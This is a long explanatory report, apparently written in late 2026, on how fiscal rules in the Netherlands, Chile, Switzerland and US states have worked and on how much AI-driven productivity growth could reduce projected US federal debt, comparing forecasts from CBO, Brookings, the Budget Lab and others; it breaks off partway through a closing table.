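From 1994, each Dutch coalition government set spending limits for its four-year term, based on a growth forecast somewhat below what it thought likely. The first plan assumed growth of about 2% a year, and the economy grew by more than 3%. Because the limits stopped ministers from spending the extra revenue, it went to reducing deficits and taxes, and the budget was in surplus by 1999. But the rule had no equivalent limit on tax cuts. The government cut taxes again in 2001, growth stalled, and in 2003 the deficit passed the European Union's limit of 3% of GDP.

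Frankel found that the forecasts of Chile's independent panels were free of optimistic bias. Since 2001 the government has based its spending on the revenue it would collect if the economy were at its trend level and copper, the main export, sold at its long-run price. One panel of outside experts supplies the figures for the trend, and another estimates the copper price for the next ten years. The finance ministry drops the experts' highest and lowest estimates and averages the rest.

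Chile's copper panel estimated a price of $0.99 a pound for the 2006 budget, and copper sold for about $3. The government saved most of the difference, and its surpluses reached nearly 8% of GDP. When copper prices and the world economy crashed, it had about $20 billion in a stabilisation fund and spent a large part of it in 2009.

But the experts relied on the same prices as everyone else, and after several years of expensive copper they had raised their long-run estimate to about $3.07 for the 2015 budget. Copper averaged about $2.50 that year and less in 2016. The panels kept politics out of the forecast, but they did not control the target for the balance, and governments loosened it. Public debt rose from about 4% of GDP in 2007 to about 40% in the mid-2020s.

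Switzerland's debt brake, which 85% of voters approved in 2001, covers both. The federal government may spend no more than

spending limit = expected revenue × (trend GDP ÷ expected GDP)

If expected revenue is 80 billion francs and the economy is 2% below its trend, the spending limit is about 81.6 billion, which allows a deficit of 1.6 billion. In a boom, the same formula requires a surplus. The government records any overspending in a special account and has to make up for it in later years. The formula avoids the problem Labonte saw in a simple trigger and needs a forecast for only one year ahead. However, the trend comes from a statistical filter applied to past GDP, so a boom that lasts long enough will raise the limit.

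The brake nearly failed when it took effect in 2003. The revenue of the boom years had just disappeared, and parliament had to phase in the brake over several years because the government could not cut spending fast enough. After that it worked as voters intended. Federal debt fell from about 130 billion francs in 2005 to about 97 billion in 2019, then rose during the pandemic under an exception for emergencies. As in Canada, budgets regularly ended in larger surpluses than planned, and critics say the country put off useful investment to pay down debt that was already low.

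### Rainy-day funds

Most US states have to balance their budgets every year, and many keep a rainy-day fund for recessions. In 2000 the states' reserves and leftover balances were unusually high, at about 10% of a year's spending. By 2003 they were down to about 3%, and the states had to cut spending and raise taxes to close gaps of more than $200 billion over several years. The reserves were enough for an ordinary recession, but the states had built their extra revenue from the 1990s into their regular budgets, and much of it had come from taxes on capital gains.

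California added a rule to its constitution in 2014 to address this problem. Each year the state must set aside 1.5% of its general revenue, plus any capital gains tax receipts above 8% of its general tax revenue. For the first 15 years, half of this money goes to paying down debts and half to a reserve.

However, once the reserve reaches 10% of general tax revenue, the rule requires further deposits to go to infrastructure instead. California reached that limit during the share price boom of 2021. When revenue fell far short of forecasts soon afterwards, legislators planned to withdraw about $12 billion over two years, which covered only part of the gap.

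### Pensions that can go down

A fund that shares its losses with retirees needs a smaller reserve. Wisconsin's retirement system assumes that the money backing current retirees' pensions will earn 5% a year, which is low for a public plan. Pensions rise when returns, smoothed over five years, exceed that rate. When returns fall short, the system can take back earlier increases, but it cannot cut a pension below its starting amount.

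The system's main fund lost about 26% in 2008. Retirees who had earlier increases to lose took cuts for five years running:

| Year | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in pension | −2.1% | −1.3% | −1.2% | −7.0% | −9.6% |

Together these came to about 20%. The plan stayed close to fully funded, and employers now pay about 7% of salary for most workers, compared with an average of almost 32% for public plans nationally.

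In December 1999 Wisconsin's legislators repeated California's mistake of raising pensions for years people had already worked. They also credited $4 billion of investment gains ahead of schedule, which helped to give retirees an increase of about 17% in 2000. Unlike California, Wisconsin could later take much of that increase back. People who had retired recently had few increases to lose, so the largest cuts fell on the oldest retirees, who had the least chance of earning more. Once retirees are back at their starting pensions, any further losses fall on workers and employers.

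Dutch workplace pensions go further. Funds aim to raise benefits with wages or prices, but only if they can afford to, and they can cut benefits as a last resort. Since 2007 they have had to value what they owe at market interest rates, much as Rauh recommended for American states. At the end of 2007 the average fund held assets worth 144% of what it owed, and a year later 95%. Most funds stopped increasing pensions, and 68 of them cut benefits in April 2013, by about 2% on average.

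Market interest rates kept falling after that, which made every future pension look more expensive. The largest fund, ABP, earned excellent returns and more than doubled its assets between 2008 and 2019, but still could not afford to raise pensions with inflation, so retirees' buying power shrank. After rates rose in 2022, ABP was able to raise pensions by about 12% at the start of 2023. That year a new law began to replace the system with individual accounts, in which pensions rise and fall more directly with investment returns. The funds have until 2028 to switch.

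## What AI is expected to add to productivity, and what the data show

In February 2026 CBO included AI in its baseline projection for the first time. It assumed that AI would add 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth in nonfarm businesses over the next decade, according to Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* That adds up to 1% over ten years. Because these businesses make up about three-quarters of the economy, the direct gain in GDP is about 0.75%, and extra investment by more productive firms would raise it to roughly 1%. CBO expects AI to make the economy larger by that amount by 2036, according to Bove (2026) in *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out*.

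CBO expected a small effect because firms take years to build a technology like AI into their work. It saw a wide range of possible outcomes. AI might speed up the invention of new products, or it might only keep innovation going at the pace of the past two decades, according to Quartz's *Trump's tariffs amount to self-inflicted blows that will drag down the economy*. The second outcome is plausible because TFP grows as new technologies arrive, and any forecast based on past growth already assumes that more will come. Dynan and colleagues point to evidence that output per person has grown at a fairly steady rate for 150 years, although major technologies arrived only now and then. If AI is just the next such technology, a forecaster who adds its full effect to the old trend counts some progress twice.

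AI's gain also has to make up for a workforce that is barely growing. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that real GDP will grow 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. The Trump administration expects 3.0%, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. After ten years, the faster growth rate would produce an economy about 12% larger, and the gain CBO expects from AI would close about a twelfth of that gap. The administration also attributes faster growth to its tax cuts and deregulation, but CBO estimates the 2025 tax act's effect at 0.7% of GDP, which would close little more of the gap.

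### The forecasts side by side

Forecasts from before 2025 are now mostly of historical interest because they relied on studies of the first chatbots. Goldman Sachs economists estimated in 2023 that generative AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for the ten years after most firms adopted it. In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by less than 0.66% in total over a decade. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) describes his estimate as deliberately conservative.

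*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), a newer forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model research group at the University of Pennsylvania, uses Acemoglu's method and finds a gain more than twice as large as his. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, expects labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year. In remarks reported by 冯 (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* for the Chinese business news service Yicai, he dismissed the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

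| Forecaster | Published | Method | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 2023 | Tasks that AI could do, plus past adoption rates | +1.5 points a year on labour productivity growth, after wide adoption |
| Acemoglu | 2024 | Task-based formula | TFP less than 0.66% higher after ten years |
| Arnon | September 2025 | Task-based formula with an adoption curve | TFP and GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 |
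| CBO | February 2026 | Gradual adoption of applications already in production | +0.1 points a year on TFP growth, GDP about 1% higher by 2036 |
| Furman, quoted by 冯 | July 2026 | Judgement | Labour productivity growth of about 2.5%, up from 1.5% |
| Dynan and colleagues | July 2026 | Illustrative scenarios, with no probabilities attached | +0.5 or +1 point a year on TFP growth, on top of CBO's figure |

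The rows are only roughly comparable, because the same technology adds more to labour productivity than to TFP.

Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director who co-wrote the scenarios, said he would now assume a bigger boost from AI than CBO did, but that he didn't think anybody could know, according to Columbia Gorge News. Even his team's most extreme scenario, which raises GDP growth by a full percentage point, would leave growth slightly below the administration's 3%. In that scenario, AI also permanently displaces many workers, and the number of people with jobs falls by 6%.

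### How a task-based estimate works

Acemoglu's method comes from a simple result in economics: if one part of the economy becomes cheaper to run, TFP rises by the saving multiplied by that part's share of GDP. For AI, this gives

TFP gain = share of GDP exposed × share of that worth automating × saving on each task × adoption

Arnon began with a classification by Eloundou and colleagues, who rated how much of each work task AI could do at high quality. He ignored tasks where AI could do less than half the work and weighted the others by how much it could do. He then averaged the tasks in each occupation and weighted the occupations by their total pay. By this measure, office and administrative work was 75.5% exposed to AI, computer and mathematical jobs 62.6%, and construction 8.9%. Across the whole economy, 40% of labour income was exposed, and he assumed the same was true of GDP.

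Acemoglu used the same classification and got about 20%. Most of the difference comes from tasks where AI could do between 50% and 90% of the work. Eloundou and colleagues gave this group a score of 0.5. Acemoglu took that to mean that AI could do exactly half the work, and left the group out because he counted only tasks where AI could do more than half.

Both then assumed that firms would find it worthwhile to automate only 23% of the exposed tasks. In Arnon's estimate, those tasks account for about 9% of GDP. He took an average labour saving of 25% from seven studies of workers using AI tools. Labour is only part of the cost of a task, so the saving on the whole task is smaller. The table uses a labour share of 60% of the cost, and its figure for Acemoglu's saving is calculated backwards from his total.

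| | Exposed | Worth automating | Share of GDP affected | Saving on total cost | TFP gain at full adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 20% | 23% | 4.6% | 14% | 0.66% |
| Arnon, tools of 2025 | 40% | 23% | 9.2% | 15% | 1.4% |
| Arnon, after two decades or more | – | – | 15% | 24% | 3.6% |
| Invented case | 40% | 50% | 20% | 24% | 4.8% |

Arnon multiplied the result by an adoption rate based on how personal computers, the internet and cloud computing spread through workplaces. Each reached 40% to 50% of workers within about a decade. On this path, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and a peak of about 0.2 in 2032. The contribution then fades as adoption levels off. By 2075, TFP is 3.7% higher than it would have been without AI.

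### Which inputs AI has overtaken

Recent progress has made several of these inputs out of date. The 23% comes from a 2024 study by Svanberg and colleagues of when replacing workers with computer vision, software that interprets images, would save money. Computer vision was never a close match for AI that writes text and code, and the cost of running AI has fallen fast. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that better algorithms alone make models three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a task that cost $9 to automate in 2024 costs $1 two years later, and many more tasks become worth automating.

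The 25% saving is also dated. In the studies behind it, people wrote 40% faster with ChatGPT-3.5 and programmed 56% faster with an early version of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code. Customer service agents with an AI assistant completed 14% more tasks. In nearly all of these experiments, AI helped a person with individual steps of a job, while current systems carry out software tasks that would take a skilled person hours. The exposure ratings describe what language models could do when Eloundou and colleagues published them in 2024.

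If half of the exposed tasks are now worth automating and the saving has already reached the 40% that Arnon expected only after decades, the gain is 4.8% (last row of the table). Spread over ten years, that is about half a percentage point a year, similar to Dynan and colleagues' first three scenarios and five times CBO's assumption.

Updating the inputs does not always raise the estimate, though. Experiments tend to pick well-defined tasks where AI helps, and firms still have to check the output. Arnon's formula also leaves out changes in quality, new products and any effect of AI on research. The effect on research could be much larger than everything the formula includes.

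### The case against an AI boom so far

US labour productivity grew about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown 2.4% a year since 2022. In July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington published *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, in which Philip Luck, who runs its economics programme, argued that the many people who credit AI for the faster growth are probably wrong.

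Growth in output per hour can rise because output grows faster or because hours grow more slowly. Labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly through 2025 than from 2013 to 2019, while output growth barely changed. In round numbers, if output grows 2.5% a year and hours grow 1.2%, productivity grows 1.3%. If growth in hours then falls to 0.1% and output growth stays the same, productivity growth rises to 2.4%.

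A technology that replaces workers could produce this pattern too. But firms that replace workers with machines normally buy more machines, and growth in capital input also fell. Luck calculated that the slowdown in labour input was large enough to account for the entire speed-up in TFP, leaving a slightly negative remainder for technology. This rules out a contribution from technology only if firms cut hours for unrelated reasons, because ordinary growth accounting counts making the same amount with fewer hours as higher productivity.

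Luck therefore looked at which industries had cut hours. If AI were responsible, the industries that use it most should have cut hours the most or had the largest pickup in productivity growth. He tried six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, including one based on Anthropic's data on about two million conversations with its model Claude. None predicted which industries cut back on labour after 2022, or where productivity sped up through 2024.

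Labour hoarding predicted the cuts much better. In 2020 and 2021 many firms kept more workers than they needed because they expected demand to return and did not want to hire again. Luck found that the industries that had held on to the most surplus workers through 2021 later cut back the most, and the relationship was statistically significant. When he put hoarding and each AI measure into the same regression to separate their effects, only hoarding predicted the cuts. Shedding surplus workers raises a firm's output per hour only once, so this kind of growth should not last.

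From 1995 to 2000, by contrast, output grew about 5% a year, well above its usual 3%, and productivity rose with it. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, productivity jumped because hours fell faster than output, and Luck thinks recent years look more like those periods. Hours were rising even from 1987 to 1995, the quiet early years of the personal computer.

This evidence counts heavily against the claim that AI caused the speed-up of 2022 to 2024, but it is a weak test of the forecasts for the next decade. Arnon projects that AI will add only 0.01 points to growth in 2025, far too little to move a whole industry by 2024, so his forecast and CBO's would both lead one to expect a null result. Luck's industry data also end in 2024, before companies began to use AI agents widely.

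Federal Reserve researchers Carollo and colleagues, using different methods, also judged AI's effect on aggregate productivity to be small so far. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026. They believed the speed-up in productivity growth probably reflected causes that predated the spread of generative AI. Adoption was rising quickly, but most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. The researchers still thought large and lasting gains were likely later.

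The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a version of TFP that removes the effect of using existing workers and equipment more intensively. If a restaurant serves a third more customers with the same kitchen and staff, its output per hour rises although its technology has not improved. Over the year to the first quarter of 2026, this adjusted TFP grew 0.07%, while labour productivity grew about 2.5%. Most of the difference came from investment and heavier use of equipment and labour. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) reports the same main explanation from Federal Reserve research. Economists have to infer how hard people and machines are working, largely from hours per worker, so one year of the adjusted series is a rough guide.

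Building data centres adds to demand, so AI can raise the use of workers and equipment without making anyone more productive. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) ran a simulation with the Federal Reserve's economic model and estimated that the data centre boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, since the United States imports most of the equipment. Including the accompanying rise in share prices brought the estimate to 0.6%. He also saw signs of a gain from productivity, but called them small and debatable.

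The demand also pushes up interest rates. According to Lawder and Cowan, the administration and Kevin Warsh, its nominee to lead the Federal Reserve, had argued that AI would allow lower rates. In January, the Congressional Budget Office (2026) projected that the Federal Reserve's main rate would fall to 3.4% by the end of the year. In early December, Mutikani (2026) reported in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* that the Federal Reserve was about to raise it to between 4.00% and 4.25%.

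### The case that the boom is real

Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December. The bureau had first estimated productivity growth at 3.6%. Output rose 4.9% and hours did not change. Over the whole year productivity rose 2.4%, and since the end of 2019 it has grown 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle.

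If firms were only shedding workers they had hoarded in 2021, the productivity gains should have been fading by now. Revised data also support the optimists. In March the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 but left output unchanged, which raised its estimate of productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. Productivity at nonfinancial corporations was 5.0% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. In manufacturing, where generative AI can take over fewer tasks, it fell by 0.1%.

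The most direct evidence of AI's effect on productivity comes from the information sector, which includes software, publishing and telecommunications. Since generative AI arrived, the sector's productivity has grown much faster than usual and much faster than productivity in the rest of the economy, according to *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (FRED Blog, Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026). The sector makes up about a twentieth of GDP, so even if its productivity grew five percentage points faster than before, it would add only about a quarter of a point to national growth.

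Furman thinks AI has contributed to the speed-up, perhaps half a percentage point in total since 2019, but doubts that it is the main cause. He divides firms into three groups. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI but have nothing to sell from it yet, so their productivity has dropped, which puts them at the bottom of the productivity J-curve. Most have hardly started. Perhaps a tenth have worked out how to use it and are seeing large gains. He expects the first two groups to follow them even if the models never improve again.

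Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told the same reporter that there had been no "AI miracle". By his calculation, the gains of 2024 and 2025 did not come from TFP, and TFP had fallen in 2026. He was speaking in July, when the latest figures covered a weak first quarter. Productivity grew 0.3% in that quarter, revised down from 0.8%, according to Quartz (2026). Two quarters later it was growing at 4.9%, so neither figure is much evidence on its own.

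The past year's data are mixed on Luck's test. Output rose 2.6%, about half the pace of the late 1990s, and hours rose 0.2%, so by that standard the economy does not look like the internet boom. But the test will become harder to meet. CBO now expects the population to grow only 0.3% a year over the next decade, so even a real technology boom could raise output without raising hours.

### The forecasts that were too low

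People who worry about too much optimism can point to the productivity data. But in October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared 18 months of other forecasts with what had happened and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI (Todd 2026, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
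| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

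Todd was more bullish on AI than most. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated its progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

AI has progressed faster in mathematics than most researchers expected. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, AI appeared to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about how fluids flow.

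Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace would last, so he guessed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. Nearly the same reasoning made forecasters slow to recognise the productivity boom of the 1990s. He also tended to expect test scores to rise by equal amounts when they were doubling, so after a score had gone from 2% to 4%, he would expect 6% next instead of 8%.

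Forecasts of AI capability and revenue erred in the same direction, but forecasts for the wider economy did not. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's own forecast may prove too high only for revenue, which he expected to reach $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026.

### How capability can outrun productivity

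AI revenue is large for such a young industry but small relative to the US economy. CBO's projections imply US GDP of about $32 trillion in 2026, so $100 billion a year in AI revenue is about 0.3% of GDP, and some of that money comes from abroad. The revenue forecasts were off by months, but even an error twice as large would hardly change GDP growth.

A firm's productivity gain from AI also depends on the parts of the job that AI does not do. Suppose an engineer spends 30% of her time writing code and the rest in meetings, testing and talking to customers. If AI doubles her coding speed, she does the same work in 85% of the time, and her output per hour rises 18%. If AI makes her a hundred times faster at coding, she still needs about 70% of the time, and her output per hour rises only 42%. To gain much more, the firm has to change the other 70% of her job.

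If AI helped with 5.7% of work across the economy at the end of 2025 and saved a quarter of the time on it, it freed about 1.4% of all working hours. Spread over the three years since ChatGPT appeared, that is almost half a point of productivity growth a year, which would explain a good part of the speed-up. The 1.4% total is also much more than Furman's estimate of half a point since 2019. The most likely reason for the gap is that people do not turn all the time they save into more output. They take breaks, check the AI's work, or finish early and wait for a colleague, and an employer sees a gain only after changing schedules or staffing. Neither estimate is precise enough to rule out the other.

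Firms with old routines have to redesign them before the larger gains appear, as factory owners did with electric motors. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Rinehart (2026) compared AI to the dynamo and to the microscope, which helped people make other inventions. Gains from new inventions are hard to forecast, and they depend more directly on what the best models can do. A model that solves a hard problem in materials or medicine could raise productivity in industries where hardly anyone uses AI, but only after someone develops, tests and builds the product. Carollo and colleagues think AI is already speeding up research.

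Even a large gain would show up slowly in measured productivity. If AI raised trend productivity growth by half a percentage point from 2027, the updating rule that closely matches past forecasts would raise the official estimate by less than a quarter of a point by 2032. A forecaster can raise the estimate sooner by relying on what AI can do, as Elmendorf would, but then has to guess how fast firms will change.

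## What AI growth would do to public debt, and who is counting on it

In February 2026 CBO projected that federal debt held by the public would rise from 101% of GDP that year to 120% in 2036, above the record of 106% set in 1946. The projection already includes the small productivity gain that CBO expects from AI. The yearly deficit would grow from 5.8% of GDP to 6.7% because rising interest costs would outweigh a fall in the primary deficit, which excludes interest, from 2.6% to 2.1%.

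Projected deficits from 2027 to 2036 total $24.4 trillion. According to CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026), primary deficits make up $8.3 trillion of this, so about two-thirds is interest. Non-interest spending is a larger share of GDP than before the pandemic, almost entirely because the population is ageing and federal health costs are growing quickly.

CBO's figures imply that the government will pay an average interest rate of about 3.8% on its debt over the decade, while the economy grows about 3.9% a year including inflation. The effects of interest and growth on the debt-to-GDP ratio nearly cancel out, so the ratio rises each year by roughly the primary deficit, which excludes interest payments. Primary deficits averaging 2.1% of GDP over ten years account for nearly all of the projected increase. An AI boom could slow the rise by raising growth further above the interest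 rate or by shrinking the primary deficit.

### What an extra point of growth is worth

By a CBO rule of thumb, which CSIS cites, productivity growth that is 0.1 percentage points faster every year reduces deficits by about $300 billion over ten years. At that rate, a full extra point would reduce them by about $3 trillion, or an eighth of the projected $24.4 trillion. This scaling is approximate, because extra growth compounds and a big boom could affect wages and interest rates in ways that a small change would not.

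With $3 trillion less debt and an economy 10% larger, debt would reach about 103% of GDP in 2036 instead of 120%. About two-thirds of that improvement comes from dividing the debt by a larger GDP. Congress could get most of the same improvement by holding non-interest spending at 18.3% of GDP, its average from 1970 to 2019, which CBO estimates would leave debt at about 106%.

CBO estimates that the 2025 reconciliation act added $4.7 trillion to ten-year deficits and that higher tariffs reduced them by $3.0 trillion. An extra percentage point of annual productivity growth for a decade would reduce deficits by about as much as the tariffs, which is not enough to offset the act.

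### From faster growth to the Treasury

Tax revenue grows with the economy, but hardly any faster, even though rising pay pushes some people into higher tax brackets. Dynan and colleagues report that if total factor productivity grew half a percentage point a year faster for thirty years, revenue would rise by only 0.14% of GDP. Most of the improvement in public debt has to come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy.

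If AI raises productivity, Social Security spending would grow more slowly than the economy for a while. A new retiree's initial pension depends on past wages across the economy, so it rises with productivity, but after that it rises only with prices. If AI makes wages 10% higher in 2036 than they would have been, someone who retires soon afterwards gets a pension roughly 10% higher, while someone who retired in 2026 gets nothing extra. The saving shrinks as newer retirees replace older ones. Kent Smetters of the Penn Wharton Budget Model expects Social Security to provide little relief because new claims follow wages, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *AI boom will be no free pass for debt-laden major economies*. He added that if productivity raises private pay, the government will have to pay its own workers more too.

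AI's effect on health spending is harder to predict. Administration takes up about a quarter of US health spending, and software could do much of that work. But Riedl (2026), in *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget*, points out that health providers and insurers have often kept the gains from past improvements. Earlier diagnosis can reduce treatment costs or lead to unnecessary treatment. Better medicine would also let people live longer and draw benefits for more years. A Brookings team estimated that a highly disruptive AI boom could add 3 million people of retirement age by 2036, according to Bove (2026), in *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*.

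The tax revenue from a boom also depends on what kind of income it produces. The top federal tax rate is 37% on wages, 23.8% on long-term capital gains and 21% on company profits. Retirement accounts and charitable endowments, which own a lot of shares, pay little or no tax. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) describes estimates by the Budget Lab at Yale, a research group that models federal policy. In its rapid-growth scenario, GDP grows 3.3% a year and workers' share of income falls. Federal revenue in 2030 would be $216 billion higher, about a tenth of the deficit CBO projects for that year. With slow AI growth, revenue would barely change.

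Workers who lose their jobs stop paying tax on wages and may need help. An earlier Budget Lab study, reported in Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026), tested how much this could cost. The study assumed that productivity would grow 2.5% a year for five years, up from 1.8% a year over the past decade, and varied what happened to workers.

| Budget Lab scenario | Debt in 2035, % of GDP |
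|---|---|
| No AI surge | 118 |
| Surge with full employment | 100 |
| Surge, with many people leaving the workforce and receiving $5,500 a year | 108 |
| The same, but receiving $42,000 a year | 112 |

The smaller payment is about equal to current unemployment benefits, and the larger is equal to the average retirement benefit. With the larger payment, about two-thirds of the improvement disappears. Congress would set the payment, so the gain depends partly on a political decision that nobody can forecast from the technology.

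The effect of AI growth on interest rates is the most disputed part of the debt estimates. CBO expects each percentage point of faster TFP growth to raise rates by about one point. The rise could be smaller if a boom attracts foreign savings, or larger if companies borrow heavily for computers and power stations. Riedl assumes a rise of 0.4 points and estimates that it would cost $240 billion a year by 2036, which in effect applies the higher rate to nearly all of the debt. The Brookings team estimates only about $60 billion for a larger boom.

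Borrowing costs may also rise before the revenue arrives. Long-term government bond yields were at their highest in 24 years in October 2026 (Ma, 2026, *It's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy can steady U.S. debt*). Ma attributed this partly to the strong economy and heavy borrowing by AI companies, but also to oil prices, an expected Federal Reserve rate increase and the government's own debt.

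Savings within the government would be small. Riedl estimates that cutting a tenth of the 2.2 million federal civilian jobs would save $30 billion a year, and that AI might eventually prevent $20 billion to $50 billion of fraud and mistaken payments. For about a decade, new systems would probably cost as much as they saved. When federal agencies adopted computers in the 1980s and 1990s, civilian employment outside defence stopped growing but did not fall. The armed forces have usually used their efficiency gains to add capability, and the Brookings team thinks an AI arms race could add over $350 billion to defence spending over ten years.

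### How much the offsets take back

Riedl added up these effects for one extra point of productivity growth, about the size of the speed-up in the late 1990s. By 2036 the faster growth would bring in an extra $834 billion a year in tax. Allowing for other gains, she rounded this up to a little over $1 trillion. Displaced workers would cost about $250 billion and higher interest rates $240 billion. Including the interest saved on a smaller debt, the net gain would be about $600 billion a year, a little over an eighth of the $4.4 trillion deficit she expects in 2036 if Congress keeps renewing current policies. Her figure for displaced workers is a guess from the middle of a wide range, 15% to 40% of the new revenue.

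The Brookings study *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) considers a larger boom. It simulates a traditional broad productivity shock, one that disrupts the labour market, one that mainly improves health, and a combination of all three. The traditional shock would cut the yearly deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2% by 2036 and turn the primary deficit into a surplus. Longer lives, displaced workers, lower-taxed income, higher interest rates and defence spending could then offset more than half of that gain. *Elon Musk says AI is the only way* (Pringle, 2026) puts the offset at half to two-thirds, which would leave the 2036 deficit at about 4% to 5% of GDP.

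Economic growth affects the results far more than any of the offsets does. The boom in the study is very large. CRFB's *Don't Count on Growth to Fix the Debt* (2026) calculates that growth would have to average 4.4% a year just to reduce the deficit to 3% of GDP by 2036, and 7.2% to balance the budget.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said that growth might be enough to balance the budget "without us doing anything". Riedl estimates that this would require productivity to grow about 5.5% a year permanently. She adds that such a boom would probably bring the largest job losses and demands for a universal basic income, which could cost more than $1 trillion a year.

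### Thirty years of faster growth

CBO expects debt to reach 175% of GDP by 2056. Dynan and colleagues estimated how four versions of an AI boom would change that figure if Congress did not change the law. The table also includes a variant of the fourth version.

| Scenario | Extra TFP growth, points a year | Who gets the extra income | Fall in number of workers | Debt after thirty years, % of GDP |
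|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO's projection | – | – | – | 175 |
| Shared gains | 0.5 | Everyone, in proportion | None | 136 |
| Unequal gains | 0.5 | The top fifth | None | 126 |
| Job losses | 0.5 | The top fifth | 2% | About 126 |
| Capital takes all | 1.0 | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 6% | 126 |
| Variant of "capital takes all" | 1.0 | The top fifth, as both wages and capital income | 6% | 81 |

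Greater inequality raises federal revenue in these estimates, because the top fifth of households pay an average of 25.9% of their income in federal tax, compared with 20.6% for all households. A shift from wages to capital lowers it. For the "capital takes all" scenario, the economists assumed that half of AI's extra income would come from new investments that only just cover their cost, which the government taxes at about 10%. The rest would come from existing assets and unusually high profits, taxed at 28%. They lowered the resulting average of 19% to 15% to allow for tax evasion. At that rate, the "capital takes all" scenario reduces the debt no more than the "unequal gains" scenario, despite having twice as much extra growth.

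The estimates also depend heavily on future spending restraint. In the shared-gains scenario, debt ends up 39 points lower than in CBO's projection. Of those points, 30 come from non-interest spending growing more slowly than GDP, 7 from the effect of growth and interest rates on existing debt, and only 2 from higher revenue. Pensions already being paid would lag behind wages, fewer people would qualify for benefits aimed at the poor, and the spending that Congress approves each year would fall from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056.

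Congress has not behaved this way in the past. Defence spending has shown no trend relative to GDP for three decades, and revenue and other discretionary spending have shown none for six decades. The economists therefore warn that the improvement may be "partly illusory". The 2001 surplus projections had the same weakness, because they assumed that discretionary spending would grow only with inflation while the economy boomed.

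If interest rates did not rise at all, debt in the shared-gains scenario would be a further 12 points lower, but still above 120% of GDP, compared with 101% today. The only case in the table that leaves the debt ratio lower than it is now is a very large boom whose gains go to the richest fifth as both wages and capital income.

### Can the United States grow out of its debt?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience at Southern Methodist University in September 2026 that growth of 3% a year would stabilise the debt. The following month, CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, told a conference that growth would help but was unlikely to stabilise the debt by itself. Asked how much growth would be enough, he made a back-of-the-envelope estimate that, with interest rates of 4% to 5%, the economy would have to grow 7% to 8% a year including inflation, or 5% to 6% without it. Ma reports both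 remarks, along with the Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate of 3.5% to 4% a year over a decade. CRFB's estimate is 3.3%.

The debt equation explains most of the disagreement. When debt is about 100% of GDP, growth has to exceed the interest rate by about as many percentage points as the primary deficit to keep that ratio steady. The primary deficit is now 2.6% of GDP, so at interest rates of 4% to 5% the economy has to grow about 7% to 8% a year before adjusting for inflation, which is Swagel's answer. The table applies the equation over ten years, starting from debt at 101% of GDP and adding 2.1 points a year for inflation.

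| Real growth, % a year | Average interest rate on the debt | Average primary deficit, % of GDP | Debt in 2036, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (close to CBO's baseline) | 3.8% | 2.1 | 121 |
| 3.0, and nothing else changes | 3.8% | 2.1 | 109 |
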